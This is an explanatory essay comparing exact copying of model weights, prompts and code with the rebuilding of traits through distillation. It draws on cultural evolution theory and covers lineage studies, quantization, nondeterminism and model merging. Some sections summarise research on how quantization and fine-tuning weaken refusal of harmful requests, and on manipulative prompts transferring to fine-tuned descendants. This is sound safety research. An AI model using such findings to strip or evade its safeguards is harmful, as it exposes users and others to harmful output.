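# How traits pass between AI systems: exact copying of weights, prompts and code, and rebuilding by training on generated text

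## Copying, rebuilding and what Darwinian evolution requires

An AI system can acquire a trait from another AI system in two ways. Someone can copy a file that shapes the source system's behavior, such as its learned parameters or a page of instructions, and run the copy. Or a model can train on text that another model produced, or take that text as input, and develop a similar trait through its own tendencies. A fault in a file appears in every later copy, whereas a model that learns from examples may remove the fault, exaggerate it or never pick it up. Researchers on human culture have debated much the same distinction since the 1990s, and philosophers of biology have worked out how faithful inheritance must be for natural selection to work. Both bodies of work apply to AI systems with little change.

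Most of these systems are language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A *carrier* is what physically passes from one system to another: a file of parameters, a prompt, a program, or a body of training text. A *trait* is a feature of how a model behaves. A *route* is a carrier together with the process that turns it into behavior in the receiving system. One carrier can serve two routes, since the same page of text can go into a model's input or its training data, with quite different effects.

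### Weights, prompts, fine-tuning and distillation

A neural network turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts until the output is good. A large language model has billions of weights, which developers store in a file. The same weights and input produce the same probabilities for the next piece of text, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Software usually picks a piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways. A weight file can be copied bit for bit like any other file, and developers can check that two files match by comparing their checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's whole contents. A *base model* is a model that has just finished its initial training on a very large body of text, and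 developers derive other models from it.

A *prompt* is the text that a language model receives as input. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects behavior only while it remains in the input. Companies that run chatbots usually place a *system prompt* before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can edit files or run programs, often also load a stored text called an *instruction file*. Examples include AGENTS.md, which holds a software project's working rules, and persona files, which describe a character for the model to play. Anyone can copy these texts exactly, but their effect depends on the model that receives them.

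*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. A developer makes an exact copy of the model's weights and trains the copy on new examples, such as legal questions with good answers, which changes the weights. Subtracting each of the base model's weights from the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned model gives a *task vector*, a record of everything the extra training changed. *Merging* combines the weights of several models into one, by averaging or another method, without training the new model from scratch.

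*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher answers many prompts, and training then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give those answers. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, and none of the teacher's weights are copied into it. Where those outputs don't determine how the student should behave, its behavior depends on the weights it already had.

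For any of these routes, whether the new carrier is identical to the old one is a separate question from whether the new system behaves as the old one did. *Exact copying* means that the carrier is identical bit for bit. *Reconstruction* means that the receiver rebuilds a trait from evidence of it, with its own tendencies filling in the rest. The answers to the two questions can easily differ. A perfect copy of a weight file can behave quite differently under a new system prompt, and a perfect copy of a persona file can yield a different character in a different model. A student model whose weights share nothing with its teacher's may still be hard to tell from the teacher on most questions.

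Models can also behave alike without inheritance. Two models that different companies trained on different data will both name Paris as the capital of France. Even a documented causal chain between very similar items does not prove that the later ones inherited their form from the earlier ones. The anthropologist Dan Sperber made this argument about human culture in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000).

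### What natural selection needs from inheritance

Textbooks summarize natural selection as requiring variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith tested several versions of this summary against nine difficult cases. He settled on one in which a population changes because its members vary, the variation causes different rates of reproduction, and offspring inherit the variation. The word "causes" excludes two cases that can look like selection for a trait. If tall individuals leave more offspring by luck, average height may rise without any selection. If tall individuals also happen to resist a disease, and the resistance is what lets them breed, selection acts on resistance, and height rises only because it accompanies resistance.

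Godfrey-Smith argues that selection requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do. A population could meet this condition even with very imprecise inheritance. Richard Dawkins and David Hull had earlier based their rival accounts on "replicators", things whose structure passes faithfully down the generations.

The more useful question is how Darwinian a population is. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book compares populations along several dimensions, which O'Connor (2012) lists in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Fidelity of heredity (H) is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. The others are the abundance of variation, the degree to which members compete with one another, the continuity of the fitness landscape (whether a small change in a trait makes only a small change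 in reproductive success), and the extent to which success depends on an individual's own makeup rather than on outside events such as a lightning strike. A paradigm Darwinian population scores well on these and can evolve new and useful structures. Minimal cases barely meet the three conditions, and marginal cases only approximate them. When H is too low, a population faces what biologists call error catastrophe, in which so much changes between generations that selection cannot accumulate improvements.

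O'Connor's objection to H applies directly to AI systems. Individuals have many traits, and fidelity can differ from one trait to another, so it is unclear what single number would describe the whole. Godfrey-Smith responds by giving up precision, perhaps scoring populations only as high or low, and by treating the space as an aid to thought. O'Connor doubts that coarser scores help, because they may discard the detail that distinguishes two populations. For models, it is more sensible to drop the single H and assess fidelity separately for each trait and each route of transmission, since a student model might pick up its teacher's arithmetic but not its turns of phrase.

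Godfrey-Smith also shows that a population can have all three ingredients and still not change. A standard measure of heritability is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of the average trait of each parent's offspring against the parent's own value. The line also has an intercept, which can reflect a bias in inheritance, a general tendency of offspring to have lower or higher values than their parents. In an example that Godfrey-Smith takes from Robert Brandon, the trait is wealth, wealthier parents leave more offspring, and heritability is high, at 0.74. The next generation is still exactly like the last, because offspring tend to be poorer than their parents by just enough to cancel the effect of the wealthy having more offspring.

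### Stability without copying

Biologists mostly treat biased inheritance as a complication, but it is central to cultural attraction theory. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) start with a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes writes the word correctly because she already knows how to spell it. Her notes match what the lecturer meant to write, whereas pure copying would have reproduced the error. Similarly, a child learning the word "dog" can imitate the sound but not the meaning, and has to work out from a few encounters that the word covers all dogs and no cats.

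A tradition can therefore stay stable for two reasons. People may copy it accurately, or they may copy it badly but distort it in the same direction, so that their versions keep converging on one form, the *attractor*. Claidière and colleagues give the color red as an example. Children hear the word applied to many shades, but human color vision leads them to much the same idea of a typical red. Color vision doesn't do this for "crimson" and "indigo", and their meanings vary more between people and between languages.

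A small model in the same paper shows how far this departs from selection. English speakers borrow the Latin word "data", and at first nearly all of them say it with a Latin-sounding "dar", while a few say "day". In each time step, every utterance of either form produces five more of its own kind, so neither form reproduces better. But each "dar" also produces four cases of "day", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day" produces only 0.1 of a "dar". "Day" rises from 0.1 percent of utterances to 86 percent after 40 steps and stays there, entirely because of this uneven conversion between the forms. When the conversion rates are close to zero, the equations become the ordinary ones for natural selection, so the paper calls selection a special case of attraction.

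The word "attractor" is easy to misread. Sperber meant it as a statistical description, which says that changes tend to cluster in one direction but doesn't identify the cause. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, counts four meanings, including a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point where variants cluster, and any variant whose share is growing. For AI systems, the suitable meaning is the form that repeated reconstruction tends toward, whatever the starting point. Attractors don't have to come from anything innate. As Cognition and Culture's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop* points out, one round of cultural change can set the constraints under which people rebuild things in the next. A language model's tendencies likewise come largely from text and training decisions that preceded the transmission in question.

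### How much of culture is copying?

Sperber had proposed a thought experiment to tell the two kinds of stability apart, and Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, carried it out with chains of drawings, comparing how replication and reconstruction affect them. A meaningless scribble survives a chain of people only if each of them copies it accurately, whereas a five-pointed star survives careless copying because anyone who recognizes it can draw a fresh one without the previous person's wobbles. Scott-Phillips found that cultural propagation is normally reconstructive, and that the two processes call for different explanations of stability. For replication, one has to explain how the copying gets to be so accurate, and for reconstruction, why some forms are easy to produce again and others are not.

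The title's claim is much broader than a drawing task can support. The task shows that people reconstruct drawings when they pass them on under ordinary conditions, but not how they pass on a surname or a prayer. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, had already answered the general claim by arguing that the balance between preserving and rebuilding is an empirical matter and differs from case to case. Retellings of Cinderella don't repeat each other word for word, and the pumpkin coach recurs because it is memorable. Parents mostly choose an existing name for a baby and leave it unchanged, so names become more or less common through something close to selection.

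Acerbi and Mesoudi collect evidence of both rebuilding and copying. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the first participant learned random pairings of invented words with shades of color, and each later participant learned from the pairings the previous one produced. Over 13 such generations, the invented vocabularies drew closer to the color categories of real languages. Since the first pairings were random, the order at the end must have come from the learners. Medieval scribes, by contrast, copied *The Canterbury Tales* by hand so faithfully that scholars can reconstruct the family tree of the manuscripts from their errors, much as biologists do with genes. People also have to pass on the steps for tying a Windsor knot intact, because a learner who gets nine of ten moves right ends up with a tangle and no hint of what went wrong.

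How accurately a text is copied also depends on the medium. Sharing a post online replicates it with practically no change, but some viral texts asked readers to copy and paste them by hand, and Adamic and colleagues measured a mutation rate of 11 percent in such texts. Some people copied most of the words almost perfectly while deliberately rewriting a few. Among conservatives, for example, a line saying that no one should die for want of health insurance became a line saying that no one should die because of government involvement in health care.

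The same case can count as copying or rebuilding, depending on the level of detail. Storytellers who retell Cinderella preserve the plot but rebuild the sentences. Anyone who measures fidelity therefore has to say beforehand what counts as the trait.

Acerbi and Mesoudi go further and argue that the rival schools barely disagree, because standard models of cultural evolution have always included "guided variation", in which people acquire something and then modify it in a consistent direction. Buskell denies that this is the same as attraction, because guided variation assumes a faithful first acquisition with changes afterward, whereas attraction theorists hold that the transformation happens during acquisition. The difference is concrete in AI systems, though it can look trivial in human learners, where nobody can observe an unmodified first copy. Fine-tuning resembles guided variation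 because an exact copy of the weights exists before the changes begin. In distillation, the student never contains such a copy, and any transformation happens while it learns from the teacher's outputs.

### A worked example and a test

A toy calculation makes the contrast exact. It is purely illustrative and describes no real system. Let x(t) be the value of some trait in generation t, let a be the attractor, and let c, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight of the parent's value in the offspring's:

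x(t+1) = c·x(t) + (1−c)·a

At c = 1 copying is perfect. At c = 0 every offspring lands on the attractor, whatever its parent was like. Each step multiplies the distance from the attractor by c, so after t steps

x(t) = a + cᵗ·(x(0) − a)

If a trait starts at 10 and the attractor is at 2, then with c = 0.99 its value is still about 8.5 after 20 steps, and it takes about 69 steps to lose half its original distance from the attractor. With c = 0.5, the value falls to 2.25 after five steps.

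The equation is the straight line that Godfrey-Smith uses to describe heredity, with slope c and intercept (1−c)·a, and selection is easy to add to it. Suppose that individuals with high values reproduce more, so that in every generation the average of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, is a fixed amount s above the average of the whole population. Inheritance then pulls the offspring's average back toward the attractor a. The two effects balance when the population average is s·c/(1−c) above a. That distance is 99s when c = 0.99 and s when c = 0.5. High fidelity lets selection accumulate gains in the sense that the same selection pressure, applied indefinitely, moves the population 99 times as far in the first case as in the second.

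Real cases are messier, partly because there may be several attractors. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which people see the moon either as a being with intentions or as a big rock, and drift toward whichever view they are nearer to. In this model, even a weak preference for learning from people near one view eventually brings everyone to it, so selection determines the outcome and attraction only sharpens it. Claidière and Sperber replied that this holds only if selection favors one of the attractors exactly and nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. Without those assumptions, both selection and attraction shape the result.

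The other is that raising c both makes copying more faithful and weakens the attractor. Miśta (2018), in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength*, simulated 1,000 cultural items in a space with two attractors and varied the size of the copying errors separately from the strength of the pull. With small errors, 39 percent of the items ended up close to an attractor. With large errors, only 17 to 20 percent did, because big random jumps kept moving items away. Faithful transmission and strong attraction can therefore occur together, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

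If the trait in the earlier equation starts at 2, exactly on the attractor, it stays at 2 forever for every value of c. Seeing a trait hold steady for a hundred generations therefore doesn't show whether it was copied. If the starting value is instead shifted by some amount d, the gap between its descendants and those of an unshifted source after t steps is cᵗ·d, which doesn't depend on the attractor. With c = 0.99, 82 percent of the shift remains after 20 steps, while with c = 0.5, about 3 percent remains after five.

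That comparison gives a general test for inheritance, which is to change an arbitrary detail in the source and see whether the descendants keep it. Arbitrary here means that the receiver would not have produced the detail unprompted. For example, a peculiar misspelling in a student's notes is good evidence of copying, but a correct spelling is not. The test also needs the unshifted line for comparison, because a detail that seems arbitrary to an experimenter may be one the receiver tends to produce anyway.

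Strachan, Curioni and colleagues used a related method on people in *A methodology for distinguishing copying and reconstruction in cultural transmission episodes*. They note that ordinary transmission chains often cannot separate copying from reconstruction, because both predict the same outcome. So they had the person demonstrating an action add signals that were not meant to be passed on. A learner who copies should reproduce those signals along with everything else, but the learners' versions fitted reconstruction better.

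A negative result can occur even when the receiver reproduces the substance very faithfully, because, as O'Connor explains, the receiver may discard a pointless flourish. The test therefore measures fidelity only for the detail the experimenter changed and others like it. A positive result shows that the trait depended on the source, but not that the carrier is identical, since a student model could pick up a teacher's odd habit from ten thousand examples and share none of its weights. Establishing that the carriers are identical requires comparing the files.

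## Model families on Hugging Face: weight files copied and then altered

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for anyone to download, holds the largest public collection of them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 146 models there descended from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized versions, which are smaller copies with rounded weights. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, but those descendants had already extended the family to a fifth generation.

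### From download to derivative

Someone who wants to derive a model usually starts by downloading an exact copy of an existing model's weight file. Hugging Face publishes a checksum, or hash, for each large file, so users can confirm that no bit has changed. The download also includes exact copies of two smaller files: the settings, which specify the number and size of the network's layers, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that the network processes.

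Fine-tuning can then change every weight in the copy, but it normally changes most of them only a little and leaves the layer structure and tokenizer unchanged. The hash doesn't measure the size of the change, because a file with one altered weight fails the check just as an unrelated file does.

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual technique for making an adapter, the developer freezes the copied weights and trains two thin matrices to go with each large one. When the model runs, the software adds the product of the thin matrices to the frozen weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a small adapter for it might have 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The base file stays identical bit for bit, so a user who removes the adapter gets the original model back.

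Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of allowed values, usually without further training, so that the file takes up less memory. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.02, 0.131 and 0.137 both become 0.14, and nobody can recover the difference from the rounded file. An 8-bit copy has 256 possible values for each weight and a 4-bit copy has 16, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. Developers can also merge several parents into one model, which a later section covers.

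### Family resemblance in the metadata

Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for 1.86 million models. The metadata includes details such as a model's license, languages and task, and its parent if the developer declared one. The researchers used the declared parents to draw family trees. To measure resemblance, they counted how often each term appeared in a model's metadata, counted rare terms more heavily, and calculated how closely the results for two models matched. They borrowed terms from genetics and treated the metadata as the models' DNA.

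Members of the same family resembled one another considerably more than randomly chosen models did. But siblings (two fine-tunes of the same parent) were on average more alike than parent and child, whereas random mutation alone would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose each child's value for a trait is its parent's value plus a shift d shared by all the children and an independent random change with variance σ². The average squared difference is then d² + σ² between parent and child. Between siblings it is 2σ², because the shared shift cancels and the variances of the two random changes add. So siblings are more alike than parent and child only if d² is larger than σ².

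The changes had a common direction, and this shared part was larger than the random part. Cultural attraction theory predicts this pattern when many receivers transform what they get in the same way. But the average mostly describes large families, because a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs to it.

Individual traits also drifted in particular directions. Licenses changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child links. The twenty most common licenses can be put in an order such that 84 percent of those changes go from an earlier license to a later one, and this order runs roughly from restrictive company licenses to permissive ones. When a model derived from one under Google's Gemma license changes license, for example, the new license is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive, although Gemma's terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to include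 the Gemma agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, most often English. A parent's model card, the page that describes the model, is roughly twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

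All of this evidence comes from what people write when they publish a derivative. Replacing the Gemma license with MIT doesn't change a model's weights, and a model whose card lists only English may still answer in French as well as its parent does. Siblings may also look alike partly because publishing software fills in the same template for each. Laufer and colleagues left merges, adapters and quantized versions out of the similarity analysis, and could not include links that developers never declared. Their result is good evidence of directed change in how developers label models, but it can't establish how faithfully behavior passes from parent to child.

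### Reading descent from the weights

The weights are a more direct record of descent. Two networks that start training from different random numbers end up with very different weights, even if they train on the same data. A fine-tune starts with its parent's exact weights and usually stays close to them. Falk, Meynent and colleagues measured this in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), using ten image-recognition networks that they trained from scratch and 240 fine-tunes of them. They treated each network as a point with one coordinate per weight. The fine-tunes lay 325 units from their parents on average, while the ten original networks lay 2,753 units from one another. The distance a fine-tune moved ranged from about 3 units with one common training algorithm to 448 with another.

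Models can also have similar weights without copying. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of language models by the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer, in *Who Built This Model?* Models that one developer had trained at different sizes showed similar patterns from the first layer to the last, although none had started from another's weights. A shared architecture and training procedure is apparently enough to produce this similarity. Pairs with a common base model were even more similar, and the measure separated them perfectly from the same-developer pairs.

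A model's output is a much poorer guide to its descent. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) asked 32 models the same 250 factual questions and compared the words that each model's late layers favored. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, models fine-tuned from the same base scored 0.39, models with no known relationship scored 0.22, and models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. After a correction for differences in vocabulary, shared data still produced about as much overlap as a shared base (0.35 against 0.33).

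It is harder to tell which of two related models came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solved this with a third member of the family, which they call the witness. Fine-tuning two children of the same parent on different data moves them in nearly unrelated directions, which in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. The two children therefore lie about 90 degrees apart when viewed from the parent. The parent and one child lie in roughly similar directions when viewed from the other child, 45 degrees apart if both children moved equally far.

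The cosine of the angle is 0 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. In real families of language models, it averaged 0.02 from parents' positions and 0.55 from children's, so the model with the lower value is probably the parent. With a single witness, this rule gave the right direction in 95.3 percent of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. A variant identified the base model in all 16 families. Distinguishing a parent and child from a pair of siblings was harder, with 82.4 percent accuracy compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the researchers rounded the weights of every model in three families to 8 bits, the method still got all 37 links right when they used every available witness.

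These tests were scored against the parentage that developers had declared on Hugging Face, so a false declaration would have counted as true. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, avoided this problem by making 25 small families of seven or nine models each. Linking the models by the distance between their weights recovered every parent-child pair but did not identify which model was the parent.

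Ogawa and colleagues also tried to recover the trees without the weights, using the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Their main method picked the right parent for 74 percent of models when they used the original fine-tuning examples, and for 56 percent when they used new examples of the same kind. Random guessing would be right for at most 17 percent.

These methods can fail badly outside the conditions that suit them. Falk and colleagues tested an earlier one, MoTHer, on their image models. They scored it with F1, which penalizes both missed and false links and has a maximum of 1. MoTHer scored 0.82 when the descendants were successive snapshots of one training run, but 0 when the children of each model differed in the training algorithm. Li and colleagues have not tested their method against deliberate disguise. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with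 Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for cases where someone steals a model and alters it to hide its origin. It checks whether the change in the weights matches the change in the model's knowledge. The researchers reason that a thief would find it difficult to fake both together.

### What rounding does to behavior

Quantized copies stay very close to their originals by most measures. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of favored words, an 8-bit copy scored 0.92 against its original and a 4-bit copy scored 0.82 to 0.85, while fine-tunes of a shared base scored only 0.39. Even so, the text a copy generates can differ from the original's almost every time.

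Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with rounded copies of themselves. The test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random choice played no part. When given harmful requests, the 8-bit copies matched the originals token for token in only 7 to 35 percent of replies. Between 3 and 10 percent of replies changed from refusing to complying or the reverse. These changes canceled out, leaving the overall rate of harmful replies unchanged within the margin of error. Whether an 8-bit copy counts as faithful therefore depends on whether the trait being compared is the wording of a reply or the rate of refusal.

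At 4 bits, the rates changed in two of the three models, in opposite directions. When given the opening of a harmful reply, the 4-bit copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B continued it in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8 percent of a set of manipulative prompts, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

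Evidence from three small models points clearly to the particular pattern of 4-bit rounding errors, not just their size, as the cause of the change in behavior. Kaya tested this by shuffling the real rounding errors among the weights and adding them back. Different shuffles moved behavior in different directions, and the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them up or down changed its size nearly in proportion. A different 4-bit format, popular for running models on personal computers, did not shift the behavior of Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

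A quantized file contains a specific alteration with its own effect on behavior, and everyone who downloads the file gets the same alteration. On Hugging Face, such alterations seldom pass to new models because, as Laufer and colleagues note, developers are far less likely to build on quantized versions than on fine-tunes.

### Identical weights, different answers

An exact copy can behave just like the original when the whole setup is fixed. Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same unrounded weights on the same software and got identical text every time for both models checked. On other hardware or a busy server, the same file may give different answers even under greedy decoding.

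Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

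The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another run put "have" ahead by 46.65 to 46.64. The model picked a different word, and the rest of the text continued from there. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt under greedy decoding produced 80 different completions. Software that kept the order of additions fixed produced only one.

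A larger change to how a model is run doesn't necessarily affect its answer more. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), running a prompt in a batch of eight instead of alone changed the answer from the 58th token onward. Running it in batches of 32 and 128 did not change the answer.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small model trained to reason at length had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups, or about three problems. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, the deviation in accuracy was 1 point. Models that answer without long reasoning varied by about 2 points on the 30 problems. The variation nearly vanished when the software calculated with 32-bit numbers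 instead of 16-bit ones.

Commercial hosting adds further differences. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various hosting companies. The labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware, but through OpenRouter 26 to 92 percent of the sentences, depending on the model, got the same label every time. Switching between hosts explained only part of the variation, since for five of the eight models most of it arose within single hosts.

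Hosts also configure models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems, ran the official weights of three models and compared its results with those from commercial hosts. With some hosts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on a test of software tool use, against 37 percent in the company's own run. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the company's results, so large losses are avoidable. Artificial Analysis lists causes of the losses that include quantization, limits on answer length, and the software that interprets a model's requests to use a tool.

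A user often can't tell which of these applies. The French government's site for comparing chatbots warns in *compar:IA* (2026) that some hosts may serve lower-precision copies without saying so. A model's name on a hosting service is therefore weak evidence that the host runs the same file, let alone that the model will behave the same.

These run-to-run differences don't change the weight file. If one server's rounding leads to an odd answer, the weights are unchanged, so someone who copies them doesn't copy the oddity. The oddity could reach another model only if someone trained it on that answer. In terms of natural selection, this variation is closer to the effects of weather on a plant than to a mutation.

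### Which traits survive further training

A model that inherits another's weights can still lose some of its behavior, most clearly through fine-tuning. The best-documented loss is refusal of harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model that reliably refuses such requests becomes substantially less likely to do so after training on a specialist subject. Several studies reviewed in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found the same weakening even when the fine-tuning data was harmless.

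Researchers don't agree on why refusal is so fragile. According to one account in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply, so a small change to how replies begin can undo it. Others think the original model is hard to change through safety training and tends to return to its earlier behavior. If so, many kinds of further training would move it back toward that behavior.

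Developers can reduce the loss by mixing safety examples into the new training data. Another method, Safe LoRA, uses the task vector of the original safety training as a guide to which directions in the weights matter for safety. If a fine-tuning update departs too far from those directions, Safe LoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety* proposes repairing the fine-tuned child without further training, by transferring into it the part of the parent's weights responsible for refusal.

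An edit to a model's weights can also remain after its effect on behavior is gone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited five chat models to refuse less or answer more briefly, then trained them further. About 0.1 percent of the new examples worked against the edit that reduced refusals. Behavior recovered even though the training had not reversed the edits, so changes elsewhere in the weights must have compensated for them. Someone who inspected only the edited weights would wrongly conclude that the descendants still had the altered behavior.

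Other traits last longer, including some that nobody intended to pass on. Tan and colleagues, cited by Ogawa and colleagues, found that manipulative prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. A descendant can therefore keep its parent's weaknesses while losing some of its parent's safety training.

The model families that Ogawa and colleagues built themselves show that an inherited trait can be very specific. They fine-tuned a base model on one task, such as summarizing, and then fine-tuned the result on another, such as translation. In 22 of 24 checks, the final model still gave the exact examples from the first round a higher probability than the base model did. A model would not otherwise favor these arbitrary examples, so the result is good evidence of inheritance through the copied weights. The general skill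 that the first round was meant to teach was much harder to detect after the second. The final model gave fresh examples of the first task a higher probability than the base model did in only 11 of 24 checks.

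## Merged models: combining copied parameters from several parents

A merged model has two or more parents, unlike a fine-tuned or quantized model, which has one. Merging software reads exact copies of the parents' weight files, combines the numbers by a formula and writes a new file, leaving the parents unchanged. Running the same formula with the same settings on the same files produces the same child. Merging doesn't require training on examples, so it doesn't reconstruct traits the way distillation does. A merged model can still lose a skill or safety habit one of its parents had, because behavior depends on many weights at once and the formula changes most of them.

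### Task vectors and task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that developers can edit a model by adding and subtracting task vectors. In symbols, with θ for the full list of a model's weights, a task vector is

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

To merge several fine-tunes of one base model, a developer adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number λ and adds the result to the base:

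θ(new) = θ(base) + λ·Στ

Developers usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model.

Suppose a base model has three weights, (1.0, 2.0, −0.5), and fine-tuning changes them by τA = (0.4, 0, 0.2) in parent A and by τB = (0, −0.6, −0.2) in parent B. The merged child is the base plus λ(τA + τB). At λ = 1 the child is (1.4, 1.4, −0.5), with all of A's change to the first weight and all of B's change to the second, but the changes to the third weight cancel. At λ = 0.5 the child is (1.2, 1.7, −0.5), the average of the two parents, and each parent's changes are halved. Averaging therefore weakens changes that only one parent has. A larger λ restores them but risks more interference between the parents' changes.

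Interference is often mild because the parameter changes from separate fine-tunes, called task vectors, are nearly at right angles to each other. In image-recognition tests by Ilharco and colleagues, models made by adding two task vectors kept 98.9 percent of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2 percent.

Subtracting a task vector also works. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and the model remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text. Training on non-toxic comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8 percent.

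### Why the parents need a common ancestor

The formula assumes that a given weight does the same job in both parents, which is usually false for networks trained separately. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units, one that responds to vertical lines and one that responds to horizontal lines, and a second network has the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks give identical answers, but averaging their weights pairs each vertical-line unit with a horizontal-line unit, so the child has two identical units that respond equally to both directions.

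Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings. Ten units have about 3.6 million. Fine-tunes of the same base avoid mismatched orderings because they start from the base's ordering and keep it.

The parents' parameters also stay close together, which limits the damage from averaging. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. Song and Zheng give a standard bound, under which the averaged model's loss exceeds its two parents' average loss by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance cuts this maximum excess to a quarter.

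Falk and colleagues averaged image-recognition networks fine-tuned from different pretrained networks, so they had no common ancestor. They first used a method called Git Re-Basin to match up the networks' units. None of the averages scored above 1 percent on a test with 100 categories, which is no better than guessing. Git Re-Basin may not suit this type of network, or averaging so many models at once may be too hard.

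Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee that a merge will succeed. Falk and colleagues found that averaging fine-tunes of the same network sometimes raised accuracy if they differed only in the random numbers used in training, but almost always lowered it if they differed in another training setting, such as the learning rate.

### How TIES handles conflicting changes

In the worked example, the parents pushed the third weight in opposite directions. Such conflicts occur even between two models and become more common as the number of parents grows, according to Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*. Their method has three steps:

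1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, typically the top 20 percent, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total as the elected direction.
3. Average only the changes that agree with that direction, leaving out zeros.

Suppose that B changes the third weight by −0.3 instead of −0.2, and that trimming removes none of the changes in the example. The total change to the third weight is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the elected direction is negative. TIES drops A's change and keeps B's in full. It also keeps A's change of 0.4 to the first weight in full, because it leaves B's zero out of the average. With λ = 1 the child is (1.4, 1.4, −0.8), whereas plain averaging would give (1.2, 1.7, −0.55).

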